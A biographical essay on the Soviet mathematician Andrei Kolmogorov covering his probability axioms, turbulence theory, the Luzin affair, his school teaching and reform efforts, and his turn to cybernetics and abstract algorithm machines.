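# Andrei Kolmogorov: his mathematics, his teaching and his turn to cybernetics

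## Who was Andrei Kolmogorov, and what mathematics made his name?

Andrei Nikolaevich Kolmogorov (25 April 1903 – 20 October 1987) was a Soviet mathematician who spent his working life at Moscow State University. He is best known for the axioms on which probability theory has rested since 1933. He also founded the modern statistical theory of turbulence and did important work in logic, topology, mechanics and, later, the theory of information and algorithms. In the 1950s he took up cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines, living organisms and groups of them. In April 1961, after almost four decades of work in mathematics, he argued in a public lecture that it is possible in principle to build living and thinking beings.

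### From Luzin's school to the Academy

Kolmogorov entered Moscow University in 1920 and for a short time also studied metallurgy at another institute. His student Vladimir Tihomirov explains in *Радость математического открытия* (2023) ("The Joy of Mathematical Discovery") that few people then made a living from science, and Kolmogorov wanted an engineering trade. He was also drawn to history. At seventeen he gave a seminar talk on landholding in Novgorod, based on his statistical analysis of land registers from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The historian Sergei Bakhrushin praised the work but told him that he had only one proof, and that a historian needs at least five. Tihomirov wonders whether the disappointment pushed him towards mathematics, where one proof is enough. According to Datta (2026), in *The Man Who Tamed Uncertainty*, the anecdote may be apocryphal, but the research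 was real, as the manuscript was found among Kolmogorov's papers after his death.

The central figure in Moscow mathematics in those years was Nikolai Luzin (1883–1950), who had gathered a circle of young people to work on set theory and functions of a real variable. In an interview with the film director Aleksandr Marutyan, recorded in 1983 and published as *Последнее интервью* ("The Last Interview"), Kolmogorov described how such a circle works. It has a "catalogue" of open problems, and a beginner who can't solve one tries another. The supervisor decides who should work on which problem, and tells a student who has been stuck for too long to drop it for a while. Kolmogorov's own first papers, on trigonometric series, all addressed problems of this kind.

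The best known of them concerns Fourier series, which represent a function as an infinite sum of sines and cosines. Luzin wanted to know whether the Fourier series of every square-integrable function (one whose square has a finite integral) converges at almost every point, meaning everywhere outside a set of total length zero. In June 1922, aged nineteen, Kolmogorov constructed an integrable function whose Fourier series diverges at almost every point, and in 1926 he constructed one whose series diverges at every point. These functions are integrable but not square-integrable, so Luzin's question stayed open until 1966, when Lennart Carleson proved that the answer is yes. But the 1922 example showed that integrability alone doesn't guarantee convergence at almost every point, and it made Kolmogorov known abroad while he was still an undergraduate.

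He graduated in 1925 and stayed on for four years as Luzin's postgraduate student. His first paper on probability, written with Aleksandr Khinchin, another of Luzin's students, also appeared in 1925. From June 1930 to March 1931 he travelled to Göttingen, Munich and Paris, where he met David Hilbert, Paul Lévy and Maurice Fréchet. Moscow University made him a professor in 1931, and he directed its Institute of Mathematics from 1933 to 1939 and again from 1951 to 1953. These dates come from Tihomirov's obituary, *Andrei Nikolaevich Kolmogorov* (1988), which also lists him as head of the probability department until 1966, dean of the mechanics and mathematics faculty from 1954 to 1958, and head of mathematical logic from 1980 until his death.

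The Academy of Sciences elected Kolmogorov a full member in January 1939, when he was 35, without first making him a corresponding member, as was usual. He credited the physicists, who knew his work on the natural sciences. That same year he became secretary of the Academy's physics and mathematics section. Luzin had until recently been the Academy's leading mathematician, and how Luzin lost that position is the most disputed episode in Kolmogorov's career.

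### The campaign against Luzin

On 3 July 1936 *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed an unsigned article about "enemies in Soviet masks". It alleged that Luzin wrote false praise for weak work, sent his best papers to foreign journals and his rubbish to Soviet ones, and published his students' results as his own. The Academy set up a commission, which met five times between 7 and 15 July. Many of the accusers were Luzin's former students.

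Kolmogorov attended the commission by invitation, not as a member, according to *Pavel Florensky and his world* (2023). A shorthand record survives, and Neretin (2017) reprints passages from it in *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders*. In them, Kolmogorov pressed Luzin about Pyotr Novikov, a younger member of the school, whose doctoral dissertation was still unpublished although Luzin had printed results from it. Kolmogorov asked whether Luzin considered this normal. Luzin replied that his book set out the whole content of the dissertation under Novikov's name, and Kolmogorov asked again whether that was normal. Neretin thinks it was not normal but was not, strictly speaking, plagiarism.

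Historians disagree about Kolmogorov's part in the hearing. Neretin, going by the record, calls it minimal and classes Kolmogorov's charges as scientific and ethical. The kind of charge mattered because the Academy's charter allowed it to expel a member whose activity harmed the Soviet state, and others in the room were arguing for expulsion. Kutateladze, in *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia*, counts Kolmogorov among those who were "rather active" at the meetings. The record cannot really settle the disagreement, because interested parties destroyed the official copies and the historians Sergei Demidov and Vladimir Esakov judge that the surviving typescript is probably incomplete. It is also doubtful that an ethical complaint could remain purely ethical at a hearing that *Pravda* had provoked.

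Wacław Sierpiński, a Polish mathematician and friend of Luzin, made no distinction between Kolmogorov and three other accusers. He wrote to a French colleague on 30 July that no gathering of honest people should tolerate the four, who he believed had falsely charged their old teacher. Sierpiński was writing from Poland and, as Neretin points out, was giving Luzin's side. Still, taking part was a choice. Dmitri Menshov and Nina Bari, both from the same school, resisted openly, and Glutsyuk (2022), in a review of *The Case of Academician Nikolai Nikolaevich Luzin*, names Novikov, Lyudmila Keldysh and Aleksei Lyapunov among those who stayed out of the attack. Accusing Luzin did not keep people safe either. On 9 July, an article in *Pravda* about servility criticized several of the accusers, including Kolmogorov.

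A second dispute is over who started the affair. According to Smithies's review *The 1936 Luzin affair*, Ernst Kolman, a Party ideologue, almost certainly wrote the *Pravda* article. Neretin thinks the attack came from the mathematicians themselves, specifically from the topologist Pavel Aleksandrov, who was on very bad terms with Luzin. Aleksandrov was also Kolmogorov's closest friend, and the two had bought a house together the year before. But the evidence for this version, which includes a letter Aleksandrov reportedly sent to a well-connected official, concerns Aleksandrov and not Kolmogorov.

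Luzin escaped with a warning. He lost his university post and his influence over appointments, but remained an academician. His relations with Kolmogorov did not recover. In 1946, after Luzin had spoken against Aleksandrov's election to the Academy, Kolmogorov slapped him in the face. The mathematician Lev Pontryagin described the incident in a letter that December. But after Aleksandrov's death in 1982, Kolmogorov persuaded Soviet mathematicians to honour Luzin again, in time for the centenary of his birth. The Russian Academy of Sciences reversed the 1936 decision in 2012.

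### The axioms of probability

Kolmogorov published his most famous work, *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Foundations of the Theory of Probability), in German in 1933, three years before the affair. It has only 62 pages. He told Marutyan that he had meant from the start to build a more logical system of concepts for a whole science, a project that did not come from Luzin's catalogue.

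Probability needed a better definition. For two centuries mathematicians had defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally likely cases. This works for dice and cards but fails when the possibilities form a continuum. Joseph Bertrand gave the standard example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Picking the chord's two ends at random on the circumference gives 1/3, picking its distance from the centre at random gives 1/2, and picking its midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The old definition offers no way to choose among these answers. Richard von Mises proposed to define probability as the limit of a frequency in an endless series of trials, but that made an idealised infinite sequence the starting point of the theory.

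Kolmogorov started from a set, usually written Ω, that contains every possible outcome of a trial. An event is a subset of Ω, and it happens if the actual outcome belongs to it. Each event A receives a number P(A), its probability, under three rules:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. P(Ω) = 1, so it is certain that some outcome occurs.
3. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …, even when the list is infinite.

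For one throw of a die, Ω is the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and "an even number" is the event {2, 4, 6}. If the die is fair, each face has probability 1/6, so by the third rule an even number has probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. A loaded die that shows six half the time and each other face one time in ten also satisfies the rules, but its probability of an even number is 7/10. The axioms fix how to calculate from the basic probabilities, but choosing those probabilities, and so deciding whether a die is fair, is left to experiment or judgement.

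The infinite case of the third rule applies when there is no fixed limit on the number of throws. Suppose that two people take turns with a fair die and the first to throw a six wins. The player who starts can win on throw 1, 3, 5 and so on. No two of these events can happen together, so the rule allows their probabilities, 1/6, (5/6)² × 1/6, (5/6)⁴ × 1/6 and so on, to be added, which gives that player a 6/11 chance of winning. The rule is most important for theorems about the long run. According to the strong law of large numbers, the share of sixes in an unending series of throws settles down to 1/6 with probability one. Additivity over finite lists is not enough to prove this.

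Length, area and volume obey the same first and third rules. Mathematicians call any such assignment of sizes to sets a measure, and Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue had worked out the theory of measure and integration around 1900. Kolmogorov defined probability as a measure whose total is 1, so he could use their results directly. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 falls in an interval with a probability equal to the interval's length. Any single number then has probability zero, even though one of them is picked. A random quantity, such as a player's winnings, becomes a function on Ω, and its average value becomes an integral. Some subsets of the continuum are so irregular that they have no length, so the theory assigns probabilities to a specified family of events rather than to every subset.

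Treating probability as a measure also cleared up a puzzle about conditional probability. Suppose a point picked at random on a globe lies on a particular great circle. If the circle is the equator, treated as the limit of ever thinner bands of latitude, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on it. If the circle is a meridian, treated as the limit of ever thinner wedges between lines of longitude, the point is more likely to be near the equator than near the poles, since each wedge is widest there. These answers seem to conflict, because turning the globe can move one circle onto the other. Datta explains that a circle has no area, so the condition has probability zero and the usual formula would divide by zero. The answer depends on which family of events the circle is taken to belong to, and measure theory allowed Kolmogorov to say this exactly.

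The study of processes that unfold in time gained the most. In 1931 Kolmogorov had published a paper on what are now called Markov processes, in which the future depends on the present state, not on the path that led to it. For such a process, the probability of going from state i to state k in time s + t is the sum, over all intermediate states j, of the probability of going from i to j in time s multiplied by the probability of going from j to k in time t. He used such relations to derive differential equations for how the probabilities change, which connected probability with the mathematics physicists already used for diffusion. When Marutyan asked him about the high points of his life, he named the axioms and the foundations of the general theory of random processes.

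Few of the individual ideas in the 1933 book were new. Borel had used infinite additivity in probability in 1909, and Fréchet, Hugo Steinhaus and others had since moved towards measure theory. Datta follows the historians Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk in seeing the book as above all a work of synthesis. This was still an achievement, because Hilbert had asked for axioms of probability in 1900, in the sixth of his list of problems, and nobody had produced a complete system. MacTutor's biography *Andrey Nikolaevich Kolmogorov* quotes Lévy's later recollection that he realised, as soon as he saw the book, that he had missed the opportunity himself.

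### Turbulence

Kolmogorov worked quite differently on turbulence. He told Marutyan that when pure mathematics could take a physical problem no further, he studied the experimental data closely, tried to guess at regularities in it, and drew careful conclusions from these admitted hypotheses.

In a turbulent flow, such as a fast river or the wind behind a building, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn. Energy passes down this cascade until the eddies are so small that friction within the fluid turns their motion into heat. In 1941 Kolmogorov proposed that at scales much smaller than the largest eddies, the statistics of the motion are the same in every direction and don't depend on what set the fluid moving. He also proposed that over a middle range of scales, still too large for friction to matter, these statistics depend only on distance and on ε, the energy that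 passes down the cascade per second for each kilogram of fluid.

The main law then follows from the units alone. The average squared difference between the velocities at two points a distance r apart has units of metres squared per second squared. Since ε has units of metres squared per second cubed, the only combination of ε and r that fits is (εr) to the power 2/3. The average therefore grows as r to the power 2/3, so eight times the distance gives four times the value. The Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' *Kolmogorov, Andrei Nikolaevich* (2007) credits this two-thirds law jointly to Kolmogorov and his student Aleksandr Obukhov.

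The theory appeared in three short notes at the start of the war and could easily have gone unnoticed. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor asked his student George Batchelor to make sense of them, and Batchelor wrote a long article that introduced the theory to the rest of the world. Tihomirov believes that without this article, others would have rediscovered the results and Kolmogorov would not have received the credit he deserved.

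The 1941 theory is a very good approximation, but it is not exact. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau objected early on that ε is not steady, because the fluid loses energy to heat in intense bursts that fill only a small part of it. Kolmogorov and Obukhov accepted the point and published a revised theory in 1962, in which ε varies from place to place. The correction is slight for the mean square. Experiments put the exponent near 0.70 instead of 0.67, so the value grows about 4.3 times when the distance grows eight times. The correction is larger for higher powers of the velocity difference, to which rare violent fluctuations contribute more. For the sixth power, the 1941 theory predicts an exponent of 2, and measurements give about 1.8. The 1962 formula does not fit the highest powers either, and no one has yet derived these exponents from the equations of fluid motion.

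### Other results and honours

Kolmogorov also worked from other people's data in biology. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, had asked his co-worker N. I. Ermolaeva to repeat Gregor Mendel's inheritance experiments in order to refute them. In a 1940 article, Kolmogorov pointed out that Mendel's theory predicts both an average ratio of 3 to 1 between two forms of a trait and how far individual samples should stray from that ratio. He checked this spread in Ermolaeva's results and concluded that, contrary to her own opinion, they were a brilliant new confirmation of Mendel's laws.

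In the 1950s Kolmogorov achieved two results that rank with his axioms and his turbulence theory. In dynamical systems, he showed that when a small disturbance acts on an orderly motion, like that of idealised planets, the motion stays orderly for most starting conditions. His student Vladimir Arnold and the German-born mathematician Jürgen Moser developed this result into what is now KAM theory. On Hilbert's 13th problem, Kolmogorov and Arnold proved, contrary to Hilbert's expectation, that every continuous function of three variables can be built from continuous functions of two.

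Kolmogorov's first major prize was the State Prize of 1941, then named after Stalin, which he shared with Khinchin. He shared the Lenin Prize with Arnold in 1965. In 1963 he became a Hero of Socialist Labour and won the international Balzan Prize, which also went that year to Pope John XXIII and the composer Paul Hindemith. MacTutor dates the Balzan Prize to 1962, but Tihomirov's obituary gives 1963, and Kolmogorov travelled to Rome in connection with the award in May 1963. The two sources also differ by a year on the Lobachevsky Prize, which the obituary dates to 1986. Among foreign academies, the Royal Society of London elected him in 1964, the United States National Academy of Sciences in 1967 and the Paris Academy in 1968. By MacTutor's count he also received the Order of Lenin six times, but the obituary's list of honours omits state orders.

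## What did he do as a teacher and school reformer?

Kolmogorov began to teach before he had a degree. From 1922 to 1925 he taught mathematics and physics at the Potylikha school in Moscow, an experimental school under the education ministry, while writing his first papers on Fourier series. He told Marutyan in 1983 that for quite a long time he had most wanted to be headmaster of a school, and not necessarily a mathematical one. He settled on mathematics only once he could see it was going well.

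Potylikha used the Dalton plan, a system of individual study named after the American town where it began. A subject like mathematics normally had about five lessons a week, but under the plan the teacher addressed the whole class in only one of them, and had to make good use of it with stories and demonstrations. In the others, pupils worked from a monthly task card that told them what to read and which problems to solve. A task might also be to look for a relation between two quantities and draw its graph. Pupils sat at their own tables and fetched books from a small library. The teacher sat in a corner, and they came up in turn to show their work and get a tick on the card. Sixty years later, Kolmogorov still thought there was a great deal of good in this system.

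Kolmogorov was proud of having been secretary of the school council. Each class at the school elected its own form teacher, and he was certain that his favourite class would choose him, but it chose the gym teacher. The staff explained that a gym teacher could not hold the post, and Kolmogorov won the second vote.

### University teaching and students

By his own account, he kept an ordinary timetable at the university. In a typical year he gave two hours a week to a required course, such as differential equations or probability, and two more to a special course on the newest research, some of it his own. He also ran one or two seminars in which about ten people took turns giving talks, and he began strictly individual work with those who stood out. He thought a supervisor should try to start from the same level as the learner, even with first-year students and problems whose answers he already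 knew.

Kolmogorov did some of his teaching on Sunday walks, to which he invited his own students and other people's. Boris Gnedenko, a graduate student in the 1930s whom MacTutor quotes, recalled that the group went to the country some 30 kilometres from Moscow and talked about unsolved problems, painting, architecture and literature. The walks often ended with dinner at the house Kolmogorov shared with Aleksandrov.

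His students went into very different fields. Israel Gelfand developed the theory of normed rings, which shortened the proof of a hard theorem by Norbert Wiener, later the founder of cybernetics, to a few lines. Yuri Prokhorov proved the theorem that probabilists still use to show that a sequence of random processes approaches a limit. Kolmogorov had the idea of measuring how unpredictable a moving system remains to someone who knows its past, and Yakov Sinai gave the general definition now in use in 1959. Per Martin-Löf, a Swede who studied in Moscow in the 1960s, defined a random sequence of zeros and ones as one that passes every statistical test a computer could carry out. The logician Vladimir Uspensky worked with Kolmogorov on an abstract machine for algorithms.

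Vladimir Arnold was a third-year student when he completed the solution of Hilbert's 13th problem. Kolmogorov had shown that every continuous function of many variables can be built from functions of three, and Arnold reduced the three to two. Soon afterwards Kolmogorov found a much simpler proof of a stronger result, that functions of one variable and addition are enough. For example, the product xy of two positive numbers is the exponential of log x + log y. In the interview Kolmogorov insisted that Arnold had taken the decisive step, though he claimed credit for the preparation.

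He also said that he was not as good as some of his students at organising large groups. Gelfand and Arnold could divide a field into parts, hand them out and stay in constant touch with everyone working on them. He did best alone or with one partner. The interview's editors counted only 20 joint papers among the 126 in his collected works.

### The boarding school

Kolmogorov helped to run Moscow's first mathematical olympiad, a problem-solving competition for schoolchildren, in 1935. He chaired the organising committee in 1937, 1963 and 1975, according to *Two A. N. Kolmogorov's Early Letters About Mathematics Education*. Competitions like this could find gifted children from distant villages, but the children then returned to the same village schools.

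On 23 August 1963 the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered the creation of boarding schools for mathematics and physics at the universities of Moscow and Novosibirsk. According to Avdeev, Avdeev and Avdeeva's *Специализированная школа-интернат №18 физико-математического профиля* ("Specialised Boarding School No. 18 for Physics and Mathematics"), the physicist Isaak Kikoin asked Ivan Petrovsky, the rector of Moscow University, to take responsibility for the Moscow school, and Petrovsky asked Kolmogorov to lead it. Four ministers from the defence industries signed the supporting documents, so the state evidently expected the school to serve defence as well as train good mathematicians.

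The school opened on 2 December 1963. Tihomirov explains that it took no pupils from Moscow and preferred children from villages and small towns. Kolmogorov, then sixty, interviewed the first intake himself, all winners of regional and all-Russian olympiads in mathematics and physics. Petrovsky also spoke to some of them before he signed the admission order.

By the time of the 1983 interview there were three streams, each of a hundred pupils or slightly more: the ninth grade, the tenth grade, and a one-year tenth grade that many olympiad winners joined. Mathematics could take up eleven hours a week. Two of these went to lectures for the whole stream, and Kolmogorov thought it quite important to hold two separate one-hour lectures rather than a single two-hour one. Pupils did the rest of their work in classes of up to thirty. He saw some similarity to the Dalton plan, although the organisation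 was different.

In July 1964 three pupils from the first intake won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including a gold for Gennady Arkhipov. They had been at the school for only seven months, and Arkhipov had won several olympiads before he arrived, so the medals probably reflect the selection of pupils more than the teaching. The number of pupils from that intake who went on to research is better evidence of the teaching. One of them, Nikolai Nekhoroshev, later made an important addition to KAM theory.

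Kolmogorov planned syllabuses and taught many of the lessons, and he also took the pupils on hikes and introduced them to music and literature. He wanted them to learn to think independently and to move quickly into research once they reached university, but he doesn't seem to have judged the school by how many scientists it produced. According to an obituary quoted by MacTutor, he did not worry if pupils chose another profession, so long as they stayed curious.

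### A new mathematics for every school

The boarding school housed a few hundred selected children, but the reform Kolmogorov led in the same years was for every Soviet child from the fourth grade to the tenth. Neretin (2019), a critic of the reform who had learned from trial versions of its textbooks as a boy, tells its history in *The Kolmogorov reform of mathematical education, 1970-1980*. He discusses it alongside the "New Math" in the United States and a similar reform in France.

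There was a reasonable case for change. In physics lessons, pupils learned about electrons and nuclei, while in mathematics they learned algebra from the seventeenth century and geometry from the third century BC. The country was also moving to universal secondary education, which required new textbooks anyway. Aleksei Markushevich, a mathematician and deputy education minister of the Russian republic, backed a moderate 1959 plan to add derivatives, complex numbers, vectors and more geometric transformations, such as shifts and rotations. Part of it succeeded. From 1966, older pupils had a simple algebra textbook by two schoolteachers that covered derivatives and complex numbers. As Neretin points out, the common belief that Kolmogorov brought calculus into Soviet schools is therefore wrong.

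Kolmogorov joined the reformers in 1964 and soon became their leader. By then they wanted to rebuild the whole course at once. The Soviet education ministry approved their syllabus in 1968, with the support of the Academy's mathematicians. It added the integral, and complex numbers eventually dropped out. The larger change was that sets became the common language of algebra and geometry, and geometry was to rest on transformations and vectors instead of on Euclid's chains of proofs about triangles.

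Kolmogorov wrote the new plane geometry textbook with three experienced educationalists. The first edition defined a straight line for twelve-year-olds in three steps. First, a point X lies between A and B if it differs from both and the distances AX and XB add up to AB. If A and B are 5 cm apart, a point 2 cm from A and 3 cm from B lies between them, but a point 2 cm from A and 4 cm from B does not. Second, the segment AB is the set of A, B and all the points between them. Third, the line AB is the set made up of the segment, all points X such that B lies between A and X, and all points Y such that A lies between Y and B.

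This is elegant because it derives straightness from distance alone. It also suited Kolmogorov's aim of using the course to prepare pupils gradually for the idea that geometries other than Euclid's are possible, an aim attributed to him in *Геометрия в школе* ("Geometry in School"), a collection of opinions on the subject. But a twelve-year-old already knows what a straight line is and has no reason yet to want it defined.

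The trials came too late to show whether such a course could work. Each grade built on the one before, so a full trial of grades four to ten would have taken seven years. Trials of the fourth-grade course began in 1968, and the reformers had to cut it heavily after the first year and again after the second. Trials of the sixth-grade geometry and algebra began in September 1970, the month fourth-graders across the Soviet Union started the new syllabus. Two years later those children reached the sixth grade and, in Neretin's words, "understood nothing".

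### The dispute over the reform

The reformers blamed poorly prepared teachers, organised retraining for them and kept simplifying the books. Complaints from parents still grew. In 1977 the first pupils to complete the new course reached the universities, and professors there were dissatisfied with them. In December 1978 the Academy's mathematics section, which had backed the programme ten years earlier, voted that the syllabus and textbooks were unsatisfactory.

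The reform still had defenders in the Academy. Leonid Kantorovich and Sergei Sobolev argued in the teachers' journal *Matematika v shkole* in 1979 that syllabuses were changing all over the world because life was changing, and that the Academy had discussed and approved this one. They admitted faults, but thought the critics wanted to return to an archaic course. They also wrote that the full meeting of the mathematics section had not supported the more extreme conclusions, a weak claim given how the section had voted. The section's secretary asked the journal to print the full resolution, but its editor, Rostislav Cherkasov, a co-author of Kolmogorov's geometry textbook, refused.

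Lev Pontryagin answered them in September 1980 in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's main journal. His article, which came out in Czech as *O matematice a kvalitě její výuky* (1981) ("On Mathematics and the Quality of Its Teaching"), begins with the definition of a vector in the geometry textbook for the ninth and tenth grades. A vector had always been defined as an arrow, a segment with a direction, but the textbook defined it as a transformation of space that moves every point the same distance in the same direction. The reason was that two arrows of equal length and direction in different places represent the same vector but are different sets of points, whereas the shift of all space is a single object. Pontryagin objected that nobody can use this definition in physics or mechanics, where people add forces by drawing arrows.

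Pontryagin blamed set theory for other oddities too. Two sets are equal only if they have the same members, so two separate triangles could no longer be "equal" and had to be "congruent", a word foreign to everyday Russian. He wrote that no builder asks for two congruent beams. An equation became a sentence with a variable in it, and fourth-graders practised on "The river x flows into the Caspian Sea", which is true if x is the Volga and false if it is the Dnieper. Pontryagin accepted that sets are a convenient language for professional research, but he thought that children lacked the experience to benefit from it and that time spent on definitions left too little for arithmetic, equations and trigonometry. He did not oppose modernisation as such, and he welcomed the basics of calculus and probability.

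Kolmogorov was not an author of the textbook containing the vector definition, Pontryagin's most famous example, but he did have some connection to it. *Kommunist*'s editors complained that the same person chaired both the commission that drafted the syllabus and the one that approved the syllabus and its textbooks. They did not name the chairman, but the description fits the posts that Tihomirov lists for Kolmogorov, who headed the mathematics section of the drafting commission until 1968 and then the ministry's mathematics commission until 1978.

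Some of the attack was political. Pontryagin cited a party and government resolution of December 1977 on overloaded syllabuses and reminded officials that they had to carry out such resolutions. The editors added that uncritical borrowing from abroad had led to "idealist" views of mathematics. This was a serious accusation in a state whose official philosophy was materialist, and Kolmogorov's side could hardly answer it on equal terms.

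The evidence on how well pupils coped is uneven. The editors reported a steep fall in the knowledge of university applicants but gave no figures. Universal secondary education also kept many children in mathematics lessons who would once have left school, so average results might well have fallen under any syllabus. The authorities' actions are stronger evidence that pupils struggled. The Russian republic's education ministry cut or corrected the course ten times from 1970 on. It cancelled the geometry mark for the first quarter of 1972, and geometry later disappeared from the final examinations, from 1977 by Neretin's account. The ministry was not neutral, since the Soviet ministry above it had approved the course and from 1978 the Russian one was testing replacements. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would drop a mark and an examination if pupils were coping.

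Aleksandr Abramov, who worked with Kolmogorov on education, continued to defend the reform as right and sensible. Neretin disagrees. He thinks more time and better-trained teachers would not have saved it, because the geometry textbook needed rewriting from the first page. In his view, the fatal mistake was building geometry on transformations and vectors, which are hard to teach and which students need some preparation for. The reform was also a large collective project, the kind of work Kolmogorov said suited him least.

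Pontryagin's article ended the reform. In 1982 schools received a geometry textbook by Aleksei Pogorelov. He had written it in the mid-1960s, but the reformers had passed it over because Kolmogorov wanted to write his own. It is still among the most popular in Russia. A textbook on algebra and elementary calculus that Kolmogorov edited lasted much longer than his geometry textbook and was still in print in the 2000s. Arnold later said that academicians, even his beloved teacher Kolmogorov, could not write good textbooks and should leave it to the best schoolteachers, though Pogorelov was an academician too.

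## How did he come to cybernetics?

Norbert Wiener argued in *Cybernetics* (1948) that animals and automatic machines control themselves in much the same way, by taking in signals about their own state and correcting what they do. Soviet libraries kept the book on restricted shelves, and for several years the Soviet press mentioned cybernetics only to attack it. When Kolmogorov began to support cybernetics publicly in the mid-1950s, he had already been working on algorithms and information, two of its main topics.

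### The campaign and its reversal

Soviet scientists of the late Stalin years had two duties that were hard to reconcile. Gerovitch (2001) explains in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* that they had to overtake Western science, especially in weapons research, and also "criticize and destroy" its alleged ideology. Cybernetics was an easy target for ideological criticism because it had grown out of American military research and compared people with machines. Journalists, philosophers and psychologists called it "mechanistic" for reducing life and society to mechanical processes, and "idealistic" because it dealt with information, which is not material. Some wrote that its purpose was to replace class-conscious workers with obedient machines.

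The abuse had a basis in doctrine. Dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, held that mind arises from matter but that higher forms of matter have laws of their own. Wiener described animals, machines and even economies with the same general schemes. Dmitri Pospelov, who edited *Очерки истории информатики в России* (1998) ("Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia") with Yakov Fet, thinks the authorities locked Wiener's book away because of this conflict.

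The critics praised computers, which the state needed for nuclear weapons and missiles, and condemned only the comparison with the brain. Computer specialists protected themselves by replacing "memory" with "storage" and "information" with "data". Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), argues for revising the common belief that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics. Philosophers were certainly not the only critics, but the philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii* published one of the best-known attacks, "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", in 1953 under the pseudonym "Materialist".

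The defence of cybernetics came largely from the army. Anatoly Kitov, an artillery officer who worked on computers, read Wiener's book in 1951 in the restricted library of a design bureau, according to a biography Flores published in *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022). After Stalin's death in 1953, Kitov and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov lectured on cybernetics at one research institute after another. Vladimir Korolyuk, then Kolmogorov's postgraduate student, heard Kitov address a packed meeting of the Moscow Mathematical Society in the spring of 1954. In *Rehabilitation of Cybernetics*, Korolyuk implies that nobody would have dared to contradict a man in uniform.

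Kitov, Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1955. They described the theories of information, electronic computers and automatic control, and argued that information could unite these three fields as energy had united physics. They wrote that the amount of energy in a signal hardly matters, since a telephone call can stop a factory or wish someone a happy holiday. Sobolev's name gave the article authority because he was an academician and in charge of the mathematics for nuclear weapons. The same issue carried an article by Ernst Kolman, the Party ideologue suspected of writing the 1936 attack on Luzin. The two articles were the first favourable ones on cybernetics in the Soviet press, and they made it possible to discuss the subject openly.

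### Kolmogorov's first attitude

Kolmogorov seems to have been reserved about cybernetics at first. Korolyuk recalls that Soviet mathematicians reacted badly to it because they disliked the "Hollywood methods" of its promotion. He does not say that Kolmogorov was one of them, but Kolmogorov's own later remarks suggest that he too had reservations. In January 1957 he was still making fun of admirers who treated Wiener as a prophet. In March 1962 he wrote to Vladimir Uspensky, his former student, that he had become a cyberneticist "through your efforts" and was now being seriously drawn into its general problems.

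Kolmogorov turned to cybernetics between 1955 and the end of 1956. Uspensky, whose memoirs and papers appear in the 1998 collection, writes that Kolmogorov firmly supported cybernetics while it was still weak in the Soviet Union. By December 1956 he was preparing an article on it for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*. Uspensky, the linguist Vyacheslav Ivanov and the physicist Mikhail Polivanov searched foreign journals for him and wrote summaries. On 2 April 1957 Kolmogorov gave a talk, "What Is Cybernetics?", to the Moscow Mathematical Society.

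By then defending the subject was no longer dangerous, so these dates alone can't show whether the ideas or the political thaw persuaded him. But he had spoken to the same society about information theory on 8 December 1953, when even the name of that theory was almost forbidden. He seems to have accepted the mathematics well before the larger claims that Wiener's followers made for it.

### Kolmogorov and Wiener

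The two men had separately arrived at the same problem, how to predict a random process from its own past. Suppose each day's temperature differs from the seasonal average by 0.8 times the previous day's difference, plus an unpredictable random change. If today is 5 degrees above average, the best forecast for tomorrow is 4 degrees above. The random change limits how accurate any forecast can be. Kolmogorov published the general theory for sequences like this, whose statistics stay the same over time, in 1939 and 1941.

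Wiener solved the corresponding problem for continuous signals during the war. He was working on anti-aircraft guns, which have to fire at where a plane will be when the shell arrives. This work helped lead him to cybernetics, and he acknowledged that Kolmogorov had published on prediction first. Kolmogorov's work was therefore part of the background to cybernetics before Kolmogorov had any interest in the subject. Santos Junior's *Análise histórica sobre a evolução da cibernética na União Soviética* ("Historical Analysis of the Evolution of Cybernetics in the Soviet Union") goes further and traces the Soviet roots of cybernetics to Kolmogorov and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov in the 1920s and 1930s.

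Being called the Russian Wiener annoyed Kolmogorov, understandably, since he had published before Wiener. Wiener visited Moscow in the summer of 1960, when cybernetics was in favour, but the two did not meet.

### A machine for every algorithm

At the beginning of 1951, Kolmogorov gave Uspensky, then in his fifth year at university, a typewritten page that described an abstract machine. Mathematicians already had several exact definitions of an algorithm, a procedure that solves a class of problems by a finite list of elementary steps. Alan Turing's 1936 definition, the best known, uses an imaginary device that moves along a paper tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. Kolmogorov wanted a definition broad enough to include every algorithm without first translating it into marks on a tape. He also wanted to check that the broader definition would not make any new functions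 computable.

His machine works on a graph, a collection of points joined by links. Every point has a label from a fixed, finite list, and no two neighbours of the same point share a label. One point is active. The machine then repeats these steps:

1. It examines the part of the graph that lies within a fixed number of links of the active point.
2. It finds this pattern in a finite table of rules.
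3. It replaces the pattern with the one the table gives, which may have different points, links and labels, and a new active point. The rest of the graph stays as it was.
4. It stops if the new pattern is one that the table marks as final.

The condition on labels keeps the table finite. A point can't have more neighbours than there are labels, so only a limited number of patterns can occur around the active point.

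Turing's tape is a special case, a graph whose points stand in a row. A machine using a tape may have to pass a million squares to reach the one it needs. Kolmogorov's machine can instead build a tree that forks in two at every level, and so reach any of 1,048,576 end points in twenty steps from the top. Dmitri Grigoriev proved in 1976 that, for some tasks, Kolmogorov's machines can work in real time, keeping pace with the data as they arrive, while no Turing machine can.

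Kolmogorov published a short note on the idea in 1953 and a full paper with Uspensky in 1958. The machine computes exactly the same functions as Turing's. This is good evidence that mathematicians had found the right definition of computability, because a deliberate attempt to widen it had added nothing. That can't be proved, since the everyday idea of an exact procedure has no mathematical definition to compare with Turing's.

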